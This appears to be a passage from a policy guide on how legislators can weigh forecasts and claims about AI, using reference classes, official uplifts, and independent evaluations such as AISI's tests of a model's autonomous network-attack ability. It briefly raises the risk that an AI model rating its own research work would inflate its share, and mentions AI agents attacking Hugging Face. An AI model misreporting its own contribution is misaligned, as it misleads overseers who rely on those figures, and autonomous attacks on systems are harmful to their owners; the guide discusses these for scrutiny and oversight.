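Few witnesses have made enough dated predictions for a legislator to judge them on their own record, but she can check how similar claims by similar speakers have turned out. The share of such claims that come true is their base rate, and the past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. Companies, campaigners and governments were making predictions to regulators long before AI existed, so there are plenty of past cases, but it is hard to decide which of them are similar.

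### The outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members wrote down estimates of how long the work would take, which ranged from 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert was then asked how long similar teams had needed. He replied that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools hardly used the result.

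The expert had known all this when he gave his own estimate. He had taken what Kahneman calls the inside view, thinking about the plan and the people, and had ignored the outside view, which is how such projects usually go. Reference-class forecasting makes the outside view into a method:

1. Choose a class of past cases that is large enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new case.
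2. Find out how those cases turned out, including how widely the results varied.
3. Place the new case within that range, near the middle unless there is evidence that it differs from the rest.

The first step, choosing a reference class, is the difficult one. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents could count as a company's statement about its own industry's dangers, a forecast about software, an alarm about an attack, or a prediction about AI. Claims in these classes err in different directions, so advocates can choose the class that suits their case, much as they can choose the starting year of a trend. Flyvbjerg admits that the choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes with no precedent.

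A committee can limit this freedom by choosing several classes before it looks up the results. It should also ask what caused the errors in each class and whether the same cause applies to AI. A shared cause matters much more than a superficial resemblance, such as both cases involving computers.

### Promoters of large projects

The best data on interested forecasters come from construction. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. It used the estimate decision-makers had when they approved each project, and adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects, and the average overrun was 28 percent. Railways overran by 45 percent on average and roads by 20 percent. Estimates had not improved in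 70 years.

They concluded that the best explanation was lying. They argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost, and that honest forecasters would have improved over seven decades. They also cited interviews by Martin Wachs in which American transit planners admitted that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. But they accepted that they had not conclusively proved this, since cost figures don't show what anyone intended.

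Honest estimates can produce a similar pattern. Suppose two bridge designs would each cost £100 million, and honest engineers are equally likely to estimate £80 million or £120 million for each. A government that picks the cheaper-looking design will pick an £80 million estimate three times out of four, so it will usually overspend even though nobody was biased. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes this effect, which economists call the winner's curse. A committee that invites whichever expert has named the most striking date will have the same problem with timelines.

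AI developers resemble project promoters when they promise to build something. A chief executive who tells investors that AGI is two years away needs their money to build it, just as a rail promoter needs the government's, and both are tempted to describe a future in which nothing goes wrong. When Eurotunnel sold shares in 1987, it said in its prospectus that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the Channel tunnel cost twice the forecast.

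The cost data cover only completed projects, whereas nobody knows whether present methods will ever lead to AGI, so the data may understate the delay. They may also overstate it, because AI systems already help to build their successors and railways do not. The reference class includes only things that somebody is trying to make, so it fits "we will have AGI by 2028" fairly well but fits the swarm badly, since no company has promised to deliver one.

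### The Treasury's uplifts

The British government applies an official numerical discount to forecasts by interested parties. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, requires officials who propose a project to raise their estimates of its cost and duration and lower their estimates of its benefits. Under the current rules, in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), they base the adjustment on their own organisation's past forecast errors, and use generic percentages, called uplifts, only if they have no such record. A legislator can follow the same order, first checking how accurate the speaker's own predictions have been and using other people's only if the speaker has made too few.

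The uplifts come from a 2002 study of past government projects by the consultants Mott MacDonald. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives an upper and a lower figure for each type of project. These are some of the upper ones:

| Type of project | Added to time | Added to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% |
| Unusual buildings, such as specialist hospitals | 39% | 51% |
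| Unusual civil engineering, such as innovative railways | 25% | 66% |
| Equipment, software and leading-edge projects | 54% | 200% |

The upper figure is the average error of past projects at an early stage of planning, not the worst case. Officials start from it and reduce it only after an independent check that they have dealt with the usual causes of delay:

adjusted time = estimated time × (1 + uplift × (1 − share of causes removed))

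HM Treasury gives the example of a specialist hospital that planners expect to build in 28 months. Adding a 39 percent uplift raises the estimate to 38.9 months. The planners then show that they have hired experienced contractors, reused a proven design, surveyed the site, checked future demand and improved the business case. These steps remove about 24 percent of the causes of delay, so the uplift falls to 29.7 percent and the estimate to 36.3 months.

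The same calculation applies to a developer's forecast. AI is closest to the leading-edge category, which has an uplift of 54 percent. Adding that to the two years in Amodei's January 2026 forecast gives 37 months, which moves his date from January 2028 to February 2029. Many critics of AI companies would make a larger correction, but this one is within the range that Todd estimated for company leaders.

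Officials apply these uplifts to their own colleagues' estimates without accusing anyone of dishonesty, and promoters can reduce them. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million project starts with an uplift of £66 million. Spending £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million reduces the uplift to £36 million. A developer could similarly reduce a committee's discount by paying for evidence that answers a specific doubt.

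But a developer who knows that listeners will add a fixed uplift of 54 percent can say 16 months when he means two years. Flyvbjerg thought the method would do little about deliberate misrepresentation unless forecasters also faced penalties for being wrong.

### What regulation will cost

A firm that faces regulation has the opposite interest from a promoter, because a high cost estimate helps it persuade the government to hold back. In the 1990s, the United States limited emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Before the limits, some industry estimates put the cost of reducing emissions as high as $1,500 a ton. By early 1999, companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150.

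That is a single notorious case. In the best-known systematic study, Harrington and colleagues scored government agencies' cost estimates, and considered firms' estimates only as a possible influence on them. They compared the agencies' predictions with later studies of actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated that of 6. If the two errors were equally likely, at least 12 of 18 wrong estimates would be overestimates about 12 percent of the time, so the imbalance could be due to chance.

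The causes of these overestimates were also mostly innocent. Companies found unforeseen, cheaper ways to comply, or the rule removed less pollution than the agency expected and so cost less in total. Sometimes the agency had deliberately estimated the maximum cost. When Harrington and colleagues looked at the cost per unit of pollution removed, the main environmental and workplace agencies' estimates were too low about as often as too high. Unit cost estimates were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

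Firms may still have influenced the agencies, which depend on them for much of their data. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, blamed the agencies' overestimates on poor information from regulated industries. This is plausible, but Public Citizen has its own interest because it campaigns for stricter rules.

Harrington and colleagues wondered why, if new technology so often makes rules cheaper than expected, it hardly ever does the same for public works. Opposite interests would explain part of the difference. As Harrington's team pointed out, promoters and agencies have the same reason to keep quiet about the rising costs of public works, while regulated firms complain loudly if an agency's estimate of a rule's cost is too low.

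For AI, this class applies to claims that a rule would be ruinously expensive or would take years to obey. A legislator has good reason to discount such a claim heavily when it comes from a firm that would have to comply, and much less reason when it comes from an agency. She can also check the claim against the firm's other forecasts. If a developer expects AI to do most of its engineers' work within two years but says that safety tests would need a great many engineers, it has not accounted for the work its own AI could do on those tests.

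### Firms on the dangers of their own products

In January 1954, American cigarette makers stated in newspapers across the country that they believed their products were not injurious to health. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts how, over the following decades, the industry drowned out independent research linking smoking to lung cancer when governments were deciding what to do. Weaker federal rules overrode the states' attempts to act.

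*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares global temperature forecasts by the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, with the warming that followed. A search of 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers found 16 projections in 12 documents dating from 1977 to 2003. Depending on the measure, 63 to 83 percent of the projections matched the observed warming within the combined uncertainty. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists.

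Exxon's scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would first become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years, which proved accurate. In public, the company exaggerated the uncertainty and disparaged climate models. Five of the 12 documents were published scientific papers, so the concealment was only partial. But few legislators read those papers, and the company's public statements contradicted them.

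Supran and Oreskes have interests too, which they disclose. They have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, testified at hearings and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares. That might affect how they describe the company's motives, but it could hardly affect their comparison of published curves with thermometer readings, which anyone can repeat.

Tobacco and oil companies understated the dangers of their products, while Amodei and Altman have publicly warned about the dangers of theirs. If firms normally hide the harm their products do, it is unusual for a firm to disclose such harm, and the obvious explanation is that its leaders believe the warning. Bommasani and colleagues also caution that AI companies do not necessarily share the motives of the tobacco and oil industries.

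However, this class can't show how often such a warning is right. Historians chose tobacco and oil because the products turned out to be harmful, so the two cases suggest what firms do when a danger is real but are no evidence about firms that warned about a safe product. A warning also costs a firm less when it helps to sell the product or keep out rivals. The chemical company DuPont eventually supported limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and it owned patents on several promising substitutes. Some historians suspect it saw the limits as a chance to gain market share, but CFCs did damage the ozone layer.

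The legislator can reasonably draw two conclusions. She should give little weight to a developer's assurance that its own product is safe, because tobacco and oil companies gave the same kind of assurance. She should not heavily discount a warning just because a company makes it, though neither case gives her reason to trust the date attached to it. Exxon's private estimates were as good as anyone's, so she also has a reason to ask for internal forecasts.

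### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range nuclear missiles. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies put the existing Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the true number was probably four.

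Several parties gained from high estimates of the Soviet missile force. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, gave higher estimates than the Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Air Force's estimates and Khrushchev's boasts seemed to confirm each other, but each side had its own reason to exaggerate. Chip makers and safety campaigners agree that powerful AI is near, but their agreement has the same weakness, because each group has its own reason to exaggerate.

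The word "could" also misled politicians, who treated the 1958 estimate of what Soviet industry was able to build as a forecast of what it would build.

One famous case does not establish a base rate, though, and it is easy to find one with the opposite error. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949. So intelligence agencies can overestimate or underestimate a secretive rival. This matters for claims about Chinese AI, which both the White House and American developers cite when they argue about the pace of development.

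### Alleged false alarms

In the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a danger that did not exist. They agreed that only four were false alarms: the 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu in the United States, the restrictions on saccharin and on food irradiation, and the response to a maize disease. They rejected the rest, judging for example that the danger was real, that the science was still unsettled, or that no regulator had acted on the alarm.

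The choice of cases does not support the conclusion that fewer than 5 percent of alarms are false. The 88 cases were accusations by critics, so they exclude any false alarm that nobody complained about. They also exclude alarms that regulators never acted on, which removes many of the warnings most likely to be false, since regulators presumably ignored some of them for good reason. Unsettled cases could also raise the count. If 30 of the 88 were unsettled, and half of those dangers later proved imaginary, false alarms would rise from 4 to 19.

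The agency's job is to protect the environment, and most of the report's other chapters describe warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Its review supports a narrower conclusion, that many of the warnings that opponents of regulation cite as false alarms were not false. A lobbyist who lists past scares to dismiss a warning about AI should have to show that each one was a mistake.

An alarm can also look false because people heeded it. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January. People still argue about how much of the work was necessary. If AI companies slow down and no swarm appears by September 2027, people will have the same argument about Amodei's warning.

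### AI predictions before 2000

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, so both took about four times as long as predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. More than three times that long has passed without such machines. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

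Sceptics often cite Simon and Minsky because they knew as much about AI as anyone and ran laboratories that depended on government money. But people remember their predictions because they failed badly, and even the collection that Armstrong and Sotala analysed could include only statements that somebody had noticed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years computers would be able to pass for human in five minutes of typed conversation at least 30 percent of the time. Language models seem to have managed this by about 2024, so his slip ratio is only about 1.5.

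It is debatable whether such predictions belong in the same class as forecasts that extend METR's time horizons. Simon had seen programs prove simple theorems and assumed that harder achievements would soon follow, and people who watch AI write software may be making the same assumption. But Simon had no measure of progress or series of past results, so his ten years was a guess. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the steady improvement of chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. Both men expected much the same event in about ten years, but it came 40 years after Simon's prediction and seven years after Kurzweil's.

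This is only one pair, and Kurzweil had three more decades of evidence. A forecast based on a measured trend can also fail by extending the trend too far. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams built a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction. He later extended the law to thought itself, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams believed that coal output had doubled every ten years since 1840. At that rate, it would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1904 and 2025, but it grew roughly tenfold.

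Adams made two mistakes that a committee can check for in any trend forecast. He projected 60 years of data more than a century ahead, and he applied a trend measured in coal to thought, which he couldn't measure. METR's horizons have doubled about a dozen times since 2019, and a one-month task was about five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5. A forecast of when AI will complete one-month software tasks is therefore closer to Kurzweil's chess prediction than to Adams's law. A forecast of AGI from the same data repeats Adams's second mistake unless the forecaster can show how timed software tasks relate to everything else people do.

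Kurzweil later made forecasts well beyond chess. He accepts that any single technology eventually levels off, but argues that each one gives way to another that improves faster, and he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini note that he traces this pattern back to the Big Bang. A legislator could accept his chess forecast from the ratings alone, but she would have to accept his theory of history to believe his forecast for the 2040s.

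### Using several classes at once

Most claims about AI belong partly to several reference classes, and a legislator can apply each class to the part of the claim it fits. Amodei's swarm warning is a company's statement about a danger from its own industry, which is no reason to dismiss it. Like the missile estimate of 1958, it describes what could happen. He gave a timeline of 6 to 12 months but published no trend to support it. The Treasury's uplift would extend that to about 9 to 18 months if she treats it as a developer's schedule, while treating it like Simon's chess prediction would extend it to two to four years. She would need to know how he arrived at the timeline before she could choose between these adjustments.

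The discounts below are starting points for a speaker who has no useful record of his own.

| Reference class | Usual direction of error | Discount it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters of large projects | Too cheap and too soon | Lengthen a promised wait by up to 54 percent |
| Firms on the cost of rules | Too high, in one case tenfold | Heavy |
| Agencies on the cost of rules | Too high somewhat more often than too low | Slight |
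| Firms on their own products' dangers | Too low | Heavy for reassurance, light for a warning, no guide to its date |
| Governments on a secretive rival | Either way | No fixed amount; treat "could" as a claim about ability only |
| Alleged false alarms about health and the environment | Fewer were false than critics claimed | None merely because earlier alarms failed |
| AI predictions without a measured trend | Usually too early | Multiply the wait by 1.5 to 4 |
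| Forecasts from a measured trend | Either way | Slight close to the data, heavy far beyond it or on a different subject |

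## Checking the evidence independently

A base rate is most useful when the legislator can't see the evidence behind a claim. The more of that evidence she can inspect, the less it matters who is speaking or how accurate similar speakers have been.

### Why evidence makes the speaker matter less

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, imagines a man called Arthur who hears surprising claims about rocks from a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent, neither of whom gives reasons. Arthur thinks the geologist is 90 percent likely to be right and the teenager 10 percent. He then hears two surprising claims about physics, which he can judge by their arguments instead of by who made them, because one comes with detailed arguments and references and the other relies on several leaps of faith.

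Yudkowsky concludes that argument and authority are not symmetrical. Someone who knows only that a geologist believes a claim still has good reason to ask why. Someone who fully understands the reasons learns very little more from hearing that a geologist gave them. In symbols:

P(claim | evidence, speaker) = P(claim | evidence)

The speaker and listener are equal only if the listener has all the speaker's relevant evidence and can judge it as well as the speaker can. Legislators are seldom in that position, so a speaker's expertise and interests usually still matter somewhat.

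Suppose a regulator gives a 30 percent chance that an AI model can do what its developer claims. She thinks the developer would make the claim 95 percent of the time if it were true and 50 percent of the time if it were false, so his word raises her estimate to 45 percent. An outsider then runs a test that the model would pass 95 percent of the time if the claim were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. If the model passes, her estimate rises to 94 percent if she counts the developer's word and 89 percent if she ignores it. Counting his word therefore raises her estimate by 15 percentage points before the test but only 5 after it.

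### Selective disclosure

A company can mislead people without publishing anything false, by choosing which facts to publish. Suppose a developer has ten independent ways to measure how fast its research is going, and each has a 20 percent chance of showing a speedup when there is none. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If the developer publishes only the most impressive measure, the figure is true but almost useless as evidence, because the company would probably have had a similar one even without a real speedup. It multiplies the odds of a real speedup by at most 1.1. If the company had chosen one measure in advance, and a real speedup would show up on it 90 percent of the time, the same figure would multiply the odds by 4.5. A committee should ask what else the company measured and when it chose which results to publish.

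Legislators can't correct for selective disclosure by assuming that a developer's true pace is always slower than the published one. In the autumn of 2026, METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

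### A ladder of verification

Readers can rank claims about AI by how easily someone outside the company could have caught a mistake, from bare assertions to results that independent researchers have reproduced.

| Support for the claim | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Almost nothing | Whether anyone measured anything | Nobody |
| Company metric | A claim with no number behind it | How the company chose and calculated the number | The company |
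| Company report with methods | Mistakes that a reader can see in the method | Missing or invented data | The company |
| Outside test with company access | Invented results and most scoring errors | Anything the company withheld from the testers or from the public | A government or donors, while the company supplies access |
| Independent replication | Reliance on one company or one evaluator | Whether the test resembles real life | The researchers' own funders |

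Different parts of one claim can have different levels of support. Outside investigations support Amodei's statement that agents attacked Hugging Face, but his estimate of 6 to 12 months is a bare assertion, as is Trump's statement that the danger is a hoax. The ladder measures how well people have checked a claim, so a claim with little support may still be true, and may just be new or expensive to test.

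### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from general release. Anthropic (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a group of companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software.

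Outsiders could check very little of this at first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that 99 percent of the vulnerabilities still had to be addressed, and publishing their details would have helped attackers. The restricted release also prevented ordinary researchers from trying the model. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He is an independent developer, but his independence adds little evidence about the model's abilities until somebody has tested the model.

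The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation, of an industrial system.

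AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better on the company network about one time in five. The industrial system results make chance a less likely explanation, because no model had finished that simulation before.

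AISI's conclusion was narrower than Anthropic's. It found that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone had given it access and directed it to attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI also thought the model would have done better with a larger computing budget.

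Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with all the public evidence its staff could find. They separated two abilities that the announcement had combined, and measured one of them, exploiting known vulnerabilities, by merging the results of about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months (1 to 5). Much of the Mythos lead came from four sets of tests, one of which Anthropic had built, so the index was not wholly independent of the company.

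The evidence that the model was much better at finding vulnerabilities was weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations publicly recorded was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised Glasswing members up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much spending. The best comparison came from curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems to a "higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. Mozilla, however, thought it was as good as elite security researchers.

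Some of the dispute over whether Anthropic had exaggerated arose because people were discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Several early comparisons used the older version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing members had the newer one. Sceptics who called the two companies' models equal were right about the older version. A committee should ask which version of a model each piece of evidence concerns.

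The legislator can now accept that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, whatever she thinks of Anthropic's motives. She can also accept that it is very good at finding them, but not that it is far better at this than earlier models. These skills make Amodei's swarm more plausible, because agents would need them to take over other computers. But AISI's tests don't support his timeline, since the swarm would also have to act without instructions and defeat systems that their owners were actively defending.

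### Claims that AI now does AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. The evidence is inside the companies, so this speedup is much harder for outsiders to check than AI's hacking ability.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim depends on how often the system succeeds, which the name doesn't show. By OpenAI's November figures, its agents still failed at most tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Naam could use those figures against METR's chart only because OpenAI had published them. Critics can't make this kind of check when a company publishes only a name or a total.

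Anthropic published a more elaborate metric the same month, the R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's research on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work that Claude led rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

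Anthropic compiled the index from internal records that outsiders can't see, such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements across companies and that using AI to rate AI's own work is risky. The rise from under 1 percent is probably too large to result only from how the work was rated. But if the model rates itself generously, many cases of "collaborates" could be counted as "leads".

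Even an accurate index would not show how much faster research is going. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures "the clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. If AI takes part in a share s of the work and makes that share k times as fast, the whole speeds up by

speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it doubled the speed of the 90 percent in which it takes part, research would go 1.8 times as fast. The index is consistent with either figure and many others. The work that AI doesn't speed up soon limits the overall speedup, and The Decoder reported in June that human code review had already become Anthropic's new bottleneck.

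Anthropic's published estimates of its pace had not shown a sustained doubling. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. It reported a speedup of 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

METR checked this from outside in its assessment of 5 November. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examined internal data and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, they found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Their figure was higher than the one on the Haiku card because they included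 models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October. The public models alone would have given much weaker evidence of a speedup.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, though it was very uncertain about that share. It also warned that the overall figure might be wrong, since the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work, and it had no confidence in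 that conclusion.

A doubling also matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher now at METR, wrote in a comment quoted by Zvi that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. A developer has reason to report a high figure if it wants to sound impressive, or a low one if it wants to stay below its own safety threshold. The legislator can't tell from outside which motive was stronger, so she should prefer METR's estimate to a guess about which way the developer's figure is biased.

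### Staff surveys and two case studies

Companies often support claims about AI research with surveys of their own employees. In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

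METR had learned to distrust such estimates by running its own experiment, which IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes. METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from software projects they knew well, then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, but the tasks with AI took 19 percent longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster. They used models from early 2025, so the experiment reveals little about how useful AI is today, but it does show that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all.

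In May 2026, METR (2026) had also reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and wording, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. It repeated these objections in a second version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which allowed for changes that Anthropic planned to make. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could have noticed the small sample, but would have found it harder to judge an argument that depended substantially on private evidence.

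Researchers also don't need a company's help to test whether the models it sells can do research. Kirgis and colleagues ran such a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished academic papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result. Two papers are very little evidence, and the models were older than the ones METR studied in October.

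These findings are compatible because AI can speed up research a good deal by doing the engineering while people choose the questions and judge the answers. METR's interviews at Anthropic also suggested that AI serves mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. If a witness says that "AI is already doing AI research", a legislator can accept that AI speeds up research at one company and still reject the suggestion that the research could continue without people.

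### Tracing citations in submissions to regulators

A written submission can look well supported when all its references lead back to one source. Staff can check this without technical training:

1. List every citation attached to the claim about AI's progress.
2. Open each one and check that it supports the sentence that cites it.
3. Follow it back to whoever made the original measurement.
4. Record who produced that measurement, who paid for it, and whether the commenter did either.
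5. Count the separate measurements, not the citations.

Suppose a submission states that AI development has doubled in speed, and cites KSL, Infobae and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The submission has only one source, although the articles come from three countries and are in two languages. KSL and ETV Bharat published largely the same text, and all three articles trace back to METR's assessment. That assessment depends on data from Anthropic, which also controlled what METR could publish.

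*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) traced citations in this way on a large scale, using 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from American federal agencies. The researchers used language models to extract and classify the citations, and checked samples by hand. About one in five of the extracted citations did not match those that human readers had marked.

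Among comments of typical length, those from businesses contained about four citations, those from trade associations nearly seven, and those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies about nine or ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues found little sign in these comments that firms were overwhelming regulators with technical material, a risk other researchers had warned about, but pointed out that firms have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying and testimony.

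Many business comments cite few references, which suggests that they belong near the bottom of the ladder, where the reader has to trust the speaker. A claim with few references can still be true, and a long list can consist of weak sources. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did, so staff who want to see the evidence behind an industry's position should read the association's submission as well as its members'.

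All kinds of commenter commonly cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 made 54.8 percent of all self-citations, an average of 55 each compared with about two for everyone else. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Among the research articles that Tran and colleagues traced, 40 percent of those cited by universities were their own, compared with 16 percent for businesses. These figures don't support the statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did differ in what they cited, with 64 percent of their self-citations going to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

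An organisation may cite its own work because it is the only one that has measured something, as METR often is. A legislator shouldn't reject such a citation, but she should treat it as the organisation's own claim until someone else has checked the work.

### How independent the evaluators are

Outside tests can be trusted only as far as the testers are free to report bad news. AI companies don't pay METR, but METR's *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop giving it access. An evaluator who sees only what a company provides would also struggle to tell if the company was trying to game the review.

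The record so far suggests that METR hasn't become timid. It criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and still received much deeper access in August. It has also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using their internal models for a joint report on the models' risks, so losing one company would hurt it less. However, METR has its own interest in being important. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls that joint report the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind to date, but that judgement should come from someone outside METR.

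Government testers such as AISI don't need donors, but they too rely on companies for early access, and their budgets may grow if the danger looks serious. The legislator can worry less about these conflicts of interest when several testers with different funding reach similar results. AISI, Epoch AI and Mozilla all found Mythos Preview highly capable, although Mozilla was using it as a member of Anthropic's project.

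A company's control over publication may matter more than its money. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the heavy redactions in METR's assessment in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. These reasons are plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give them too. METR reduced this problem by securing the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's own findings depended on it.

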